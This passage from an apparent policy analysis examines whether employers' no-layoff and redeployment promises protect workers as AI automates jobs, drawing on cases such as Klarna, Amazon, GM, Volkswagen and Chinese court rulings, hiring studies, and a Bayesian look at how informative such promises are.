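| 10% | All | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10% | Half | 774 | 226 |
| 10% | None | 590 | 0 |
| 5% | Half | 881 | 119 |
| 20% | Half | 590 | 410 |

When the firm replaces half of the 10% who leave, it loses 226 jobs but hires 274 fewer people than a firm that stayed the same size. The drop in hiring is larger than the drop in jobs because fewer people leave and need replacing as the workforce shrinks.

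A firm can redeploy displaced workers by moving them into vacancies in other departments. If a firm with 10,000 staff automates 400 jobs in its claims department, and only 40 claims staff resign that year, it has 360 people to place. At 10% attrition, about 960 people leave its other departments, so it may well have room for all 360. But it then hires 360 fewer outsiders. Even a fully kept redeployment promise protects current staff partly by leaving fewer vacancies for outside applicants.

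### Klarna's hiring freeze

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring in late 2023 as it invested in AI. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people stay for about five years, so a fifth leave each year, and "by not hiring, we're simply shrinking" (ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*). According to Fortune (2024), headcount fell by 22% in a year, to 3,500, mostly through attrition, which is close to the rate Siemiatkowski described.

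SupplyChainBrain reports that Klarna shrank from 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907. Siemiatkowski attributes most of the fall to attrition. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* gives a higher 2022 figure, about 7,000, and lists layoffs among the causes. AI's role in the early reduction is also uncertain. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that AI did not directly explain the fall in 2023 but had begun to affect recruitment.

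Klarna's third-quarter revenue more than doubled, from $433 million in 2022 to $903 million in 2025, according to Computer Weekly. The company did this with about half as many people, although optimists expect growth to create other jobs for displaced staff.

Siemiatkowski won employees over by promising that part of any productivity gains would go into their pay. This gave the people who stayed a reason to welcome the freeze, while outsiders had no say in it. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that he now expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. If a fifth of the staff still leave each year, Klarna could shrink to that size from 3,000 while replacing about half of those who leave.

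### Contractors

Klarna's headcount leaves out many of the people whose work its AI took over. SupplyChainBrain reports that the company has cut its use of outsourced customer-service workers and that AI handles as much work as 853 full-time staff. Other companies employed the outsourced workers, so Klarna could end their work without laying off any of its own employees.

Call centres are especially likely to use contractors. In 2018 the Communications Workers of America, a union, reported that AT&T had eliminated more than 16,000 call-centre jobs in seven years and closed 44 centres. Speed Matters' *Report on AT&T reveals thousands of layoffs, call center closures* adds that the company was moving customer service to low-wage contractors, some of them overseas. This is the union's account, given just after 14,000 AT&T workers had authorised a strike. AT&T laid off employees when it closed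 centres, but once a contractor does the work, AT&T could automate it and truthfully report that no AT&T employee had lost a job as a result.

Suppose a bank has 600 call-centre employees and pays a contractor for another 400 workers. It installs software that does the work of 400 people and lets the contract expire. The bank has kept its no-layoff promise to all 600 employees. The contractor promised its staff nothing and will probably lay them off unless another client needs them. As in the earlier call-centre example, 400 jobs are lost, but none of them appears in the bank's figures.

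### Employees who leave without a layoff

A no-layoff promise also leaves out current employees who resign. An employer can influence who resigns by offering severance while hinting at worse terms later, or by making early retirement more attractive. A Miami Herald article on Jamie Dimon's hiring plans describes existing JPMorgan staff as being retrained, redeployed "or pushed toward early retirement".

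Relocation is harder to judge. Suppose a firm closes an office of 100 people and offers all of them the same job 300 miles away. If 35 move and 65 resign, the firm has laid off nobody. Some of the 65 would have left that year anyway, as in the Dutch study of automating firms, and resignation figures don't show how many felt they had no choice.

### The people Amazon may not hire

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on Amazon's internal plans for warehouse robots. According to the report, as quoted in RetailWire's *What Repercussions Will Result From Amazon’s Automation Push?* (2025), executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped automation would let Amazon avoid adding to its American workforce, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. That would eliminate the need for more than 600,000 new hires. The robotics team aimed to automate 75% of operations.

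The passage RetailWire quotes about Amazon's plan concerns future hires, though RetailWire's introduction describes the plan as replacing more than half a million workers. Amazon could carry out the whole plan without dismissing a warehouse worker, so a no-layoff guarantee to its existing staff would not affect the plan.

Amazon replied that leaked documents are often misleading, and that these reflected one team's view and not its overall hiring strategy. It pointed to plans to hire 250,000 seasonal workers, and to nearly 5,000 people who had completed its apprenticeship in maintaining robots and similar equipment since 2019. Seasonal hiring is weak evidence about permanent jobs in 2033, and the number of apprentices is tiny compared with 600,000. But Amazon is right that the company hasn't committed to a target just because one team set it.

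The 600,000 figure also depends on the assumption that Amazon would have doubled its sales even if it had needed to hire all those people. Without robots, its costs would probably be higher, so it might have sold less and hired fewer people.

### Whether firms are hiring fewer young people

People looking for a first job depend most on new hiring. The best-known evidence about them comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a paper first published in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect.

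From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The shortfall came mainly from less hiring. Young people in the most exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs relative to others. Departures have fallen among all age groups since 2022, which also slows a firm's efforts to shrink through attrition.

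Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap halves when they account for how many people in each occupation have a degree. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, where young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records.

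Earlier recessions provide another reason for doubt. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young and older workers across American industries after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. In the industries now most exposed to AI, young people's relative employment fell by about 15% and 18% in those periods, compared with 16% recently. Generative AI cannot have caused the earlier falls. But older workers' employment in those industries also fell after the recessions, and this time it has not.

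An ordinary hiring slowdown can produce such a pattern by itself. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses the argument that some apparent losses among entry-level workers reflect aging. Workers leave the 22-to-25 age group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks quickly when employers stop adding to it, even if those employers have nothing against young people. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the effect of AI weakens considerably after accounting for remote work, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap when they accounted for it in their own data.

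### What firms do when they adopt AI

Studies of particular employers come closer to showing cause and effect. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 multinational firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, starting in January 2023. All were already customers of GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code.

Like the Dutch firms that automated, early buyers of Copilot were already hiring more people than other firms, which would distort a simple comparison. This may explain why other research cited by Meng and Chen links Copilot to more entry-level hiring.

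Raymond and Dillon avoided the problem by using the dates of contract reviews. A large firm needs its lawyers, security staff and purchasing department to approve new software, so adding Copilot is easier when they are already reviewing the GitHub contract. Firms had set these dates before Copilot launched, so the dates should be unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's effect by taking the difference in hiring between the two groups and scaling it up, because the review did not change the decision at many firms.

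Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Departures did not rise, so these firms could have truthfully told their programmers that none of them would lose their jobs because of Copilot.

The finding is stronger than the payroll evidence because reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff afterwards. But it covers only one product up to mid-2025, and the 16 missing hires amount to only about 0.2% of an average firm's staff per quarter. Most of the slump in technical hiring had other causes, since firms that never bought Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7% to 1.8% of staff between 2022 and 2024. Eleanor Dillon works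 for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot reduces hiring is unlikely to promote it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked at a wider range of employers, using online résumés from more than 280,000 American firms. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to introduce generative AI into its work. In the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers a quarter, and 1.1 fewer left their jobs.

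The percentage fall in junior hiring is much less certain. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) gives 22%, the figure from the first version of the paper, but the May 2026 version gives about 80%. The higher figure is probably the fall divided by average hiring at all firms, most of which are far smaller than the adopters. If adopters' share of junior hiring matched their 16% share of employment, 4.0 fewer hires would be a fall of about 18%.

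Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some firms cut hiring before AI could do the work because slowing recruitment now is cheaper than laying people off later. A no-layoff promise would strengthen that motive. A firm that expects to need 100 fewer clerks in three years, and has ruled out dismissing any, has to start leaving vacancies unfilled now. No study has tested whether promises have this effect, but evidence from Sweden is consistent with it. Swedish employment rules limit whom firms can dismiss, generally requiring the newest staff to go first. According to ProMarket, Swedish employers with high exposure to AI adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25, and the change in departures was about a quarter as large.

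The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the early evidence on employment mixed, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark. But researchers who do find that AI reduces employment mostly find that it does so by reducing hiring. A record of few layoffs is therefore weak evidence that a firm still has as much work for people as before.

### A simulated ban on dismissals

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates the same economy with and without dismissals, a comparison that can't be made in a real economy. The model has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. AI systems apply for the same vacancies as people. In the main version, an AI costs 70% as much as a person.

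A firm dismisses someone when a capable AI is available and

(w − c) × 12 > F

Here w is the worker's wage, c is the cost of the AI, F is the cost of a dismissal, and 12 is the number of periods the firm looks ahead. With a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.7, the firm saves 3.6 over those periods, so it dismisses the worker if a dismissal costs 2. Fofanah models a ban by raising the dismissal cost to 8, so that no dismissal saves money.

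AI leaves 12.2 fewer people in work when dismissals are allowed and 5.0 fewer when they are banned, so the ban prevents about 60% of the loss. The rest occurs because AI fills some vacancies that people would have filled.

The result depends heavily on the price of AI. When an AI costs as much as a person, firms have no reason to dismiss anyone, yet 27.7 fewer people have work. Firms expand less when AI is expensive, and AI systems still fill many of the openings because they apply constantly and never wait for better pay. In that version, every firm could keep a no-layoff promise without preventing any of the drop in employment.

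Growth affects job losses as much as price does. If customers buy much more when prices fall, firms expand and the loss shrinks from 12.2 jobs to 0.8. If customers respond weakly, the loss rises to 21.6 jobs, 13.0 of which would still be lost under a ban. This supports the optimists' view that expansion protects workers better than anything else, though a firm can expand its sales without adding jobs, as Klarna did.

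The simulation shows that, under its assumptions, stopping dismissals need not stop job losses, and it separates the two routes by which people lose work. It cannot show how many jobs a real ban would save. Fofanah chose the settings for illustration and writes that the results "put no numbers on real markets". Wages never change in the model, and the supply of AI applicants never runs out. The range around the 5.0, from 3.9 to 6.1, reflects only chance differences between 30 runs of the program, not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

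Firms in the model also cannot redeploy people; they can only keep them where they are or dismiss them. The model's ban applies to all 25 firms, whereas a voluntary promise covers one employer that must compete with others.

### Why attrition may still be the better outcome

Shrinking through attrition spares employees the losses that follow a layoff, which often exceed a year's pay for those with long service. Someone the firm never hires loses only the difference between that job and their next best one, which may be small for a graduate with several offers. If a firm has to shrink, leaving a vacancy unfilled will usually do less harm than dismissing a 50-year-old who has spent 20 years learning the work.

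Some evidence suggests that young people have found other jobs. Meng and Chen report that 72.0% of Americans aged 22 to 25 had work between July 2025 and September 2026, compared with 72.3% in the first ten months of 2022. In the same national survey, the number of young people in exposed occupations barely changed, while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%. Raymond and Dillon also note that the engineers whom large firms did not hire may have gone to smaller employers or into other technical work.

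But an employment rate doesn't measure what those jobs pay or how much people learn in them. Firms use entry-level jobs to train people and decide whom to promote, so a graduate who misses one may lose more than the first year's difference in salary. Graduates also have worse alternatives if many employers freeze hiring at once. If one bank stops recruiting analysts, applicants can go to its competitors, but if every bank stops, they have to look for work in another industry.

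These losses are also much harder to see than layoffs. A laid-off worker knows what happened and may have a union or a lawyer, but someone who would have applied for a job can't complain about a vacancy the firm never advertised. No official count of displaced workers includes people who were never hired in the first place.

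## Whether binding commitments hold better than voluntary ones

Unions and many labour lawyers agree with the sceptics that an employer will drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, so they want someone else to have the power to enforce it. IG Metall (2025), the German metalworkers' union, attributes Volkswagen's current ban on compulsory redundancies to protests and warning strikes by tens of thousands of workers.

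Enforcement changes the relational-contract condition. If a firm that breaks its word also expects to pay a penalty, P, it keeps the promise as long as

G − P ≤ V / r

In one version of the call-centre example, the firm gained $4.5 million by dismissing the 100 people it had no vacancy for. It needed its workers' cooperation for only ten more years, which was worth $3.7 million, so it broke the promise. Suppose a court would award each of the 100 a second severance payment of $15,000. If all of them sue and win, the gain falls to $3.0 million and the firm keeps its promise, but if only half do, the gain is $3.75 million and the firm still breaks it. Whether workers are able and willing to enforce a binding commitment therefore matters at least as much as its wording.

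### AT&T's guaranteed job offer

AT&T's contract with the Communications Workers of America in the Southwest covers about 9,000 employees in five states, mainly technicians and customer-service staff. According to AT&T (2025), when the company has more people in a job than it needs, which it calls a "surplus", it first invites qualified employees to leave with severance. If too few leave, it moves people involuntarily under an Employment Security Commitment, which gives them other job options so they can stay on the payroll.

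The contract also addresses the contractor problem described earlier, at least for some work. It bars AT&T from laying off employees or cutting them to part-time hours as a result of contracting out traditional fibre work, such as installation and maintenance.

Only "qualifying" employees get an offer, and the contract lasts four years. AT&T's summaries mention no limit on how far away the new job may be, which matters because the region includes all of Texas. They also give no count of surpluses, offers or acceptances. Because severance comes first, AT&T could fully honour the commitment even if most people whose jobs are cut leave the company.

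### General Motors' jobs bank

General Motors (GM) and the United Auto Workers (UAW) created the best-known American guarantee, the jobs bank, in 1984, largely because of automation. GM wanted to install robots and reorganise its factories, and the union did not want its members to lose their jobs as a result. Workers displaced by new technology kept nearly all their pay until GM found them another post. Some trained or did community work while they waited, and others sat in a room. The original terms excluded workers laid off because of falling sales, but later contracts let them into the bank after a set number of weeks.

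GM therefore had to redeploy people or pay them to do nothing, which gave it a strong incentive to redeploy them. But GM shrank for most of the next 25 years and had few vacancies. In October 2005 the Detroit News counted about 12,000 people in the jobs banks of GM, Ford, Chrysler and the parts maker Delphi. GM's contract capped its jobs bank spending at about $2.1 billion over four years, or $525 million a year, enough for about 5,000 people at roughly $100,000 each in pay and benefits.

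GM lost more than $10 billion in 2005, about 20 times the jobs bank's yearly cap, so the jobs bank did not bankrupt the company. But the programme was very hard to defend when the carmakers asked for public money in late 2008. The UAW agreed to suspend it that December, the government's loan terms called for its end, and GM closed it in February 2009. GM filed for bankruptcy four months later and went on to cut 50,000 jobs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Volkswagen says cutting 100,000 jobs by end of decade* (2026).

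By then the guarantee had bound GM through several recessions and changes of chief executive. It protected current workers but did not keep the number of jobs from falling. The UAW represented more than 400,000 GM workers in the mid-1980s and fewer than 80,000 by 2007, after years of retirements, buyouts and sales of divisions. In 2006 alone, about 35,000 workers accepted money to leave.

### German pacts that trade pay for security

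In Germany, works councils and unions often accept lower pay or more flexible hours in return for a ban on compulsory redundancies. Since 2004 the metal industry's sector-wide agreement has let individual plants temporarily depart from its terms to protect jobs. That year Volkswagen's staff accepted a pay freeze in exchange for job security, after the company had threatened to move work abroad and about 100,000 employees had joined warning strikes. Eurofound reports that the deal saved Volkswagen an estimated €1 billion a year.

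Recent agreements on jobs in the Volkswagen group vary. PowerCo, its battery subsidiary, has ruled out redundancies for about 2,000 employees from March 2026 to the end of 2030, according to EVMagz. Porsche has agreed with its workers' representatives to cut another 5,000 jobs by 2035, mainly through attrition, partial retirement and voluntary severance.

It is hard to tell how many jobs such pacts save. Plants tend to sign them when they are in trouble, so a simple comparison with other plants makes the pacts look harmful. Labour economists including Lutz Bellmann, Olaf Hübler and John Addison have compared plants with pacts to similar plants without them, but their estimates vary with the method and the period.

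The bias can also make binding commitments look more effective than they are. Unionised employers are typically larger, older and better-paying than others, and they have more vacancies to move people into. A contract may therefore not be the cause of better outcomes there, such as the upward moves in the German reorganisation study.

### Volkswagen's guarantee under pressure

Volkswagen's history is better evidence, because the company tried to escape its commitment and its plans show what it wanted to do instead. In 1993 it had about 30,000 more workers than it needed. It cut the working week from 36 hours to 28.8, reduced pay and ruled out compulsory redundancies. Sharing out the work kept people employed with little need for redeployment. Later agreements extended the guarantee, and by 2024 it ran to 2029, according to ABC News' *Volkswagen is cancelling a no-layoffs pledge and won't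 rule out closing plants*.

Volkswagen gave notice in September 2024 that it was ending the contract. Bluewin's *VW terminates collective agreements* explains that the contract expired at the end of the year, but compulsory redundancies became possible only six months later, in July 2025. Workers therefore had almost ten months to respond, whereas a chief executive can withdraw a voluntary promise immediately.

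The contract also made it expensive for Volkswagen to leave. Volkswagen Works Council's *VW ends core of collective wage agreement* (2024) describes a "shadow wage agreement" that would take effect if the two sides had not settled by the summer of 2025. It would restore older terms, including a Christmas bonus, extra holiday pay and higher overtime rates. Almost half of the workforce would have to work one or two hours more per week, but the works council expected the extra pay to be worth far more than the extra hours. Volkswagen could have started dismissing people, but it would have had to pay everyone who remained more.

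That October, Volkswagen's management planned to close three German plants and cut pay by 10%, according to Eurofound. But the agreement it signed in December, after strikes and five rounds of talks, ruled out compulsory redundancies until the end of 2030. The union says in heise online's *Collective agreement at VW* that the company must provide €1 billion for the workforce in the first half of 2031 if the two sides reach no follow-up deal.

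Companies often open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get, so the contract may not explain the whole difference. In exchange for the new guarantee, staff also gave up a 5.5% pay rise, which goes into a fund for the restructuring. Volkswagen puts the total reduction in labour costs at €1.5 billion a year. The company will also cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030. Based on the works council's figure of 130,000 employees, that is 27% of the workforce, or about 5% a year.

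Most of these people are leaving Volkswagen rather than moving to other jobs there. About 20,000 had agreed to leave voluntarily when RTTNews published *Volkswagen On Track With Restructuring Plan; Says 20K Workers Accept Early Exit*. Märkische Oderzeitung's *Stellenabbau* (2026) identifies partial retirement and severance as the main methods so far. In October 2026, Volkswagen asked to negotiate over transfer companies, which employ surplus staff temporarily while helping them find work elsewhere.

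Public pension rules make these exits easier. In *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2609030001*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, Volkswagen asks the government to keep partial retirement available from age 55 and pensions for long-serving contributors from 63. Volkswagen expects it could sign another 13,000 to 15,000 partial-retirement agreements under those rules. Taxpayers and pension contributors would therefore bear some of the cost of avoiding layoffs.

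A harder test began on 3 September 2026, when Volkswagen's supervisory board approved a plan to cut another 50,000 jobs worldwide, for a total of 100,000. About 25,000 of the new cuts may fall in Germany, according to Steitz and Amann in *Volkswagen's surprise turnaround deal averts showdown as job cuts loom*. The plan leaves four German plants without secured production in stages from 2031 to 2034, according to Volkswagen Group. The first of those dates comes just after the job guarantee ends. Model cycles may partly explain the timing, but it also suggests that a fixed-term guarantee can delay a closure without preventing it.

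Volkswagen then cancelled most of its collective agreements, including the framework agreement, n-tv's *Volkswagen kündigt fast alle Tarifverträge* (2026) reported on 30 September. It is unclear whether the guarantee to 2030 is among them. Automotive Business' *Segue impasse entre Volkswagen e trabalhadores na Alemanha* (2026) reported that the first round of talks ended without a deal and that workers can strike once a no-strike period ends on 31 December. In early December the company still wanted a settlement by the end of the year, while the union proposed meeting again on 7 January, Autohaus' *VW-Tarifstreit* reported.

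IG Metall accuses Volkswagen of planning to breach outright another agreement, under which the company was to bring its plants in Saxony into the main company on 1 January 2027, giving them the same legal status as its other German plants (*Unmut bei VW in Saxony*, May 2026). An employer can still break a binding commitment and leave workers to pursue a claim.

Few unions have as much power as Volkswagen's. Labour holds half the seats on the supervisory board, and a special law requires two-thirds of the board to approve setting up or moving plants. The state of Lower Saxony, which has 20% of the votes, often sides with the workers. Workers at an American bank or a British retailer would have much less power to enforce a similar clause.

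| Commitment | What could release the employer | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T Southwest: another job for qualifying staff in a surplus | End of the four-year contract; staff can also take severance | No published count of offers or moves |
| GM jobs bank: nearly full pay until another job opened | Reaching the spending cap, or the union's consent | Lasted from 1984 to 2009; ended as GM sought a rescue |
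| Volkswagen, 1994–2024: no compulsory redundancies | Notice, followed by a delay and costlier pay terms | Volkswagen gave notice, then agreed a replacement before any such redundancies |
| Volkswagen, 2024–2030: no compulsory redundancies | End of 2030, with €1 billion due if no new deal follows | Tens of thousands of jobs going through voluntary exits; new dispute unresolved |

### The legal duty to look for another post

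In France and Germany, an employer has to look for another job for an employee before dismissing them for economic reasons, whether or not it promised to.

Under French law, technological change can be a ground for dismissal. But the employer must first try to train and adapt the employee, then look for a vacancy in the company and in related companies of the same group in France. The vacancy should be at the same level with equivalent pay. If there is none, the employer can offer a lower post, which the employee can refuse. An employer that skips the search risks a ruling that the dismissal had no valid cause. Damages depend on length of service and are normally capped at 20 months' pay.

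Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act applies after six months' service in workplaces with more than ten employees. A dismissal is unlawful if the employee could fill another vacancy in the same company, including after reasonable retraining or on changed terms that the employee accepts. The employer does not have to create a post or offer a promotion, and it usually has to search only its own company, not the wider group. If the works council objects that a suitable job exists and the employee sues, the employer generally has to keep the employee on until the case ends. Many disputes still end with a severance payment.

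Suppose an insurer in Munich automates the work of 50 claims clerks and has 12 vacancies in customer service. It must consider the clerks for those 12 jobs, even if it would prefer to hire younger people from outside. For the other 38, it has met its duty once it can show that it has no other suitable vacancies. The duty helps workers most at large, growing employers and does almost nothing for them when a company closes its only plant.

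Court cases are a poor guide to how often employers move people, because a successful move gives no one a reason to sue. The duty may help explain why German manufacturers kept many workers whose jobs were exposed to robots, but the German mass layoffs described earlier also happened under this law. To separate the duty's effect from that of unions and apprenticeships, researchers would need to compare similar workers with and without it and track who moved to which job.

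The European Union is also strengthening employers' duty to consult workers. According to Stan, a revised directive will require consultation before decisions such as AI layoffs, with financial penalties for employers that ignore this requirement. Consultation gives workers time and information, but it does not oblige the employer to find anyone a job.

### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

Chinese courts have dealt with AI more directly than most. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Several companies have argued that AI was such a change.

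Arbitrators and two courts in Beijing rejected this argument and ruled for an employee who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer had switched to automated collection in 2024 and abolished his department. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrators and courts reasoned that a qualifying change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, but this company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive. The company also could not prove that it had consulted him about changing his contract. The remedy for unlawful dismissal is double the statutory severance, which is usually a month's pay per year of service. Someone with 15 years' service would therefore receive 30 months' pay instead of 15.

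In Hangzhou, a quality-assurance supervisor named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models, until AI took over the work. His employer offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan, a 40% pay cut, and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled that this was not a reasonable reassignment, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). In a statement quoted in Fortune (2026), the court added that the company had not cited downsizing or operational difficulties. The ruling sets a higher standard for the alternative job than many voluntary promises, which an offer of any job might satisfy.

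In Guangzhou, a graphic designer won 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of the 41,000 yuan in severance his employer had already paid. The judge, Chen Shiyuan, wrote, "Employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees." She added that companies should offer other positions or training before ending a contract (Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026)).

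The reported remedy in these cases was money rather than another job, and the sums are small for a large company. The workers also had to bring a claim and see it through appeals. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. The authorities chose to publish the Beijing and Hangzhou cases as examples, so these cases do not show how a typical claim turns out.

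Employers also have other lawful ways to cut staff. Taylor Wessing notes that a worker can agree to leave and that a separate article of the law allows redundancies because of "major technological innovation". That article covers larger layoffs and has its own procedures, so it may be available to a company that automates a whole department but not to one that replaces a single designer.

### Kraft's promise to keep a Cadbury factory open

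Kraft's takeover of the British chocolate maker Cadbury shows how regulators can separate a forecast from a commitment. When Kraft, an American food company, made its bid in 2009, Cadbury was already planning to close its Somerdale factory near Bristol, which employed about 400 people, and move production to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. It won control in early February 2010 and announced a week later that the factory would close.

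The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft that May. It accepted that Kraft had sincerely believed its statement, but found that Kraft had no reasonable basis for the belief because it did not know enough about how far Cadbury's move to Poland had gone. The criticism damaged Kraft's reputation but did not reopen the factory or compensate its workers.

The Panel later tightened its rules, and since 2015 a bidder has had to choose between two kinds of statement. A post-offer intention statement must reflect what the bidder honestly and reasonably plans at the time. If the bidder changes its plans within 12 months, it must consult the Panel and explain the change publicly. A post-offer undertaking commits the bidder for a stated period, and the bidder can withdraw only under conditions it specified in advance. The Panel can appoint a supervisor to check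 compliance and ask a court to enforce the undertaking.

The Japanese company SoftBank gave such an undertaking when it bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016. It committed to at least doubling Arm's British workforce within five years, and the workforce roughly doubled by the September 2021 deadline. In March 2022, when the undertaking no longer applied, Arm announced plans to cut 12% to 15% of its employees, mostly in Britain and the United States. The end of the undertaking may not explain the cuts, because a sale of the company had fallen through in the meantime.

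The British rules would suit redeployment promises quite well. An employer could still make a cautious forecast, but workers would know it was only a forecast. If the employer wanted credit for a guarantee, it would have to state whom the guarantee covered, how long it lasted and what would end it.

### Whether guarantees discourage hiring

Employers mainly object that a guarantee makes every new hire a larger commitment. Suppose a firm has a one-in-ten chance of having to keep a new employee for a year without useful work, at a cost of $60,000. The guarantee then adds $6,000 to the expected cost of hiring that person. The firm may hire fewer people, use contractors or automate sooner.

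Volkswagen's recent cuts fit this pattern. The company protects existing staff from compulsory redundancy but is cutting its yearly apprentice intake from 1,400 to 600, starting in 2026, RTTNews reports. Over five years, that would mean 4,000 fewer places for young people. But Volkswagen has more capacity than it can use and might have cut apprenticeships even without the guarantee. The same doubt applies to the Swedish employers mentioned earlier.

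American courts provide a closer test of what happens when a voluntary promise becomes binding. From the late 1970s, many state courts began to treat some employers' statements about job security, such as a line in a staff handbook, as enforceable contracts. In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab compared states before and after this change. They found that the change reduced the share of people in work by roughly 1%, for example from 60% of adults to about 59.4%. Two other new legal protections against dismissal had no clear effect on employment.

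European evidence on dismissal laws is mixed. Adriana Kugler and Giovanni Pica found that after Italy made dismissals more expensive for small firms in 1990, hiring at those firms fell by about 13% and departures by about 15%, relative to larger firms. Germany twice changed the size at which small workplaces become subject to its dismissal law in the late 1990s, and Thomas Bauer, Stefan Bender and Holger Bonin found no significant effect on hiring or departures. Both studies were of small employers, so the results may not apply to a multinational with a no-layoff clause.

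An employer can weigh these costs against the staff cooperation it gains from a guarantee, as at Kaiser. A firm that expects to keep its staff also has more reason to train them.

Enforcement can also discourage employers from making promises. After American courts began to enforce promises in employee handbooks, many companies added disclaimers saying that the handbooks were not contracts and that staff could be dismissed at any time.

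## How much weight policymakers can give a promise

In countries such as France and Germany, the law requires employers to look for another post for displaced workers. Elsewhere, a policymaker often has little to go on except what a company says it will do. A promise is useful evidence if firms that will redeploy workers make it more often than firms that will not, even if making it doesn't change what a firm does.

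Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much more confident a policymaker should become:

odds after the promise = odds before it × (share of redeploying firms that promise ÷ share of other firms that promise)

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms about to automate, 40 will redeploy most of the affected staff and 60 will not. If 80% of the firms that will redeploy and 50% of the others make a promise, 62 firms will promise and 32 of those will redeploy. Knowing that a firm has made a promise therefore raises the estimated chance that it will redeploy most of its affected staff from 40% to only about 52%.

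Now suppose that breaking the promise carries a heavy penalty and is easy to detect, so only 60% of the firms that will redeploy workers and 10% of the others make it. Redeploying firms are then six times as likely as the others to make the promise, which raises the odds that a firm making it will redeploy workers to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

| Invented promise | Redeploying firms that make it (of 40) | Other firms that make it (of 60) | Chance of redeployment if a firm promises | Chance if it does not |
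|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and vague | 32 | 30 | 52% | 21% |
| Costly and checkable | 24 | 6 | 80% | 23% |
| Cheap, and the government rewards it | 38 | 54 | 41% | 25% |

The last row shows a risk for governments. If they give a tax break or a better chance at public contracts to any firm that promises redeployment, nearly all firms will promise it, and governments will learn almost nothing from the promise.

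Nobody knows the real percentages, but the research on the Business Roundtable's statement suggests that signatories were at best slightly better employers than other companies. For a promise as vague as that statement, the ratio is probably much closer to 1 than to 6.

A promise backed by a penalty might also change what firms do. If the penalty led three of the six insincere firms to redeploy people, 27 of the 30 firms that promised (90%) would do so, but the promise would have caused only three of those 27 successes.

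### What makes a promise informative

A promise is informative if it costs a firm that plans layoffs much more than a firm that plans redeployment. Agreeing to pay $1 million if the promise fails meets this test, because a firm that plans redeployment expects not to pay. Spending $1 million to advertise the promise is uninformative because it costs both firms the same.

Suppose an employer promised: "We will offer a job at no less than 90% of current pay, within 30 miles, to at least 80% of the people whose positions we remove before the end of 2028. An outside auditor will publish the count each year. Anyone who gets no offer will receive an extra $20,000." Each part makes the promise harder to evade. The 80% figure gives people something to check, unlike a vague phrase such as "huge redeployment plans." The deadline fixes when to check. The auditor stops the company from counting promotions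 as redeployments, and the payment compensates workers who get no offer.

An audit would also set a firm apart from its competitors, since LHH's survey suggests that most employers with a redeployment programme do not count how many workers they redeploy. The audit need not be expensive. In the earlier call-centre example, where 400 jobs were removed, an auditor would have to trace 400 people through the firm's own payroll.

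### New York's question about automation

Governments can make some of this checking possible by requiring firms to report why they cut jobs. American employers must already give advance notice of large layoffs under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. In March 2025, New York's labour department began asking on its WARN form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that answer yes must name the technology.

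More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reports none for the year after the change.

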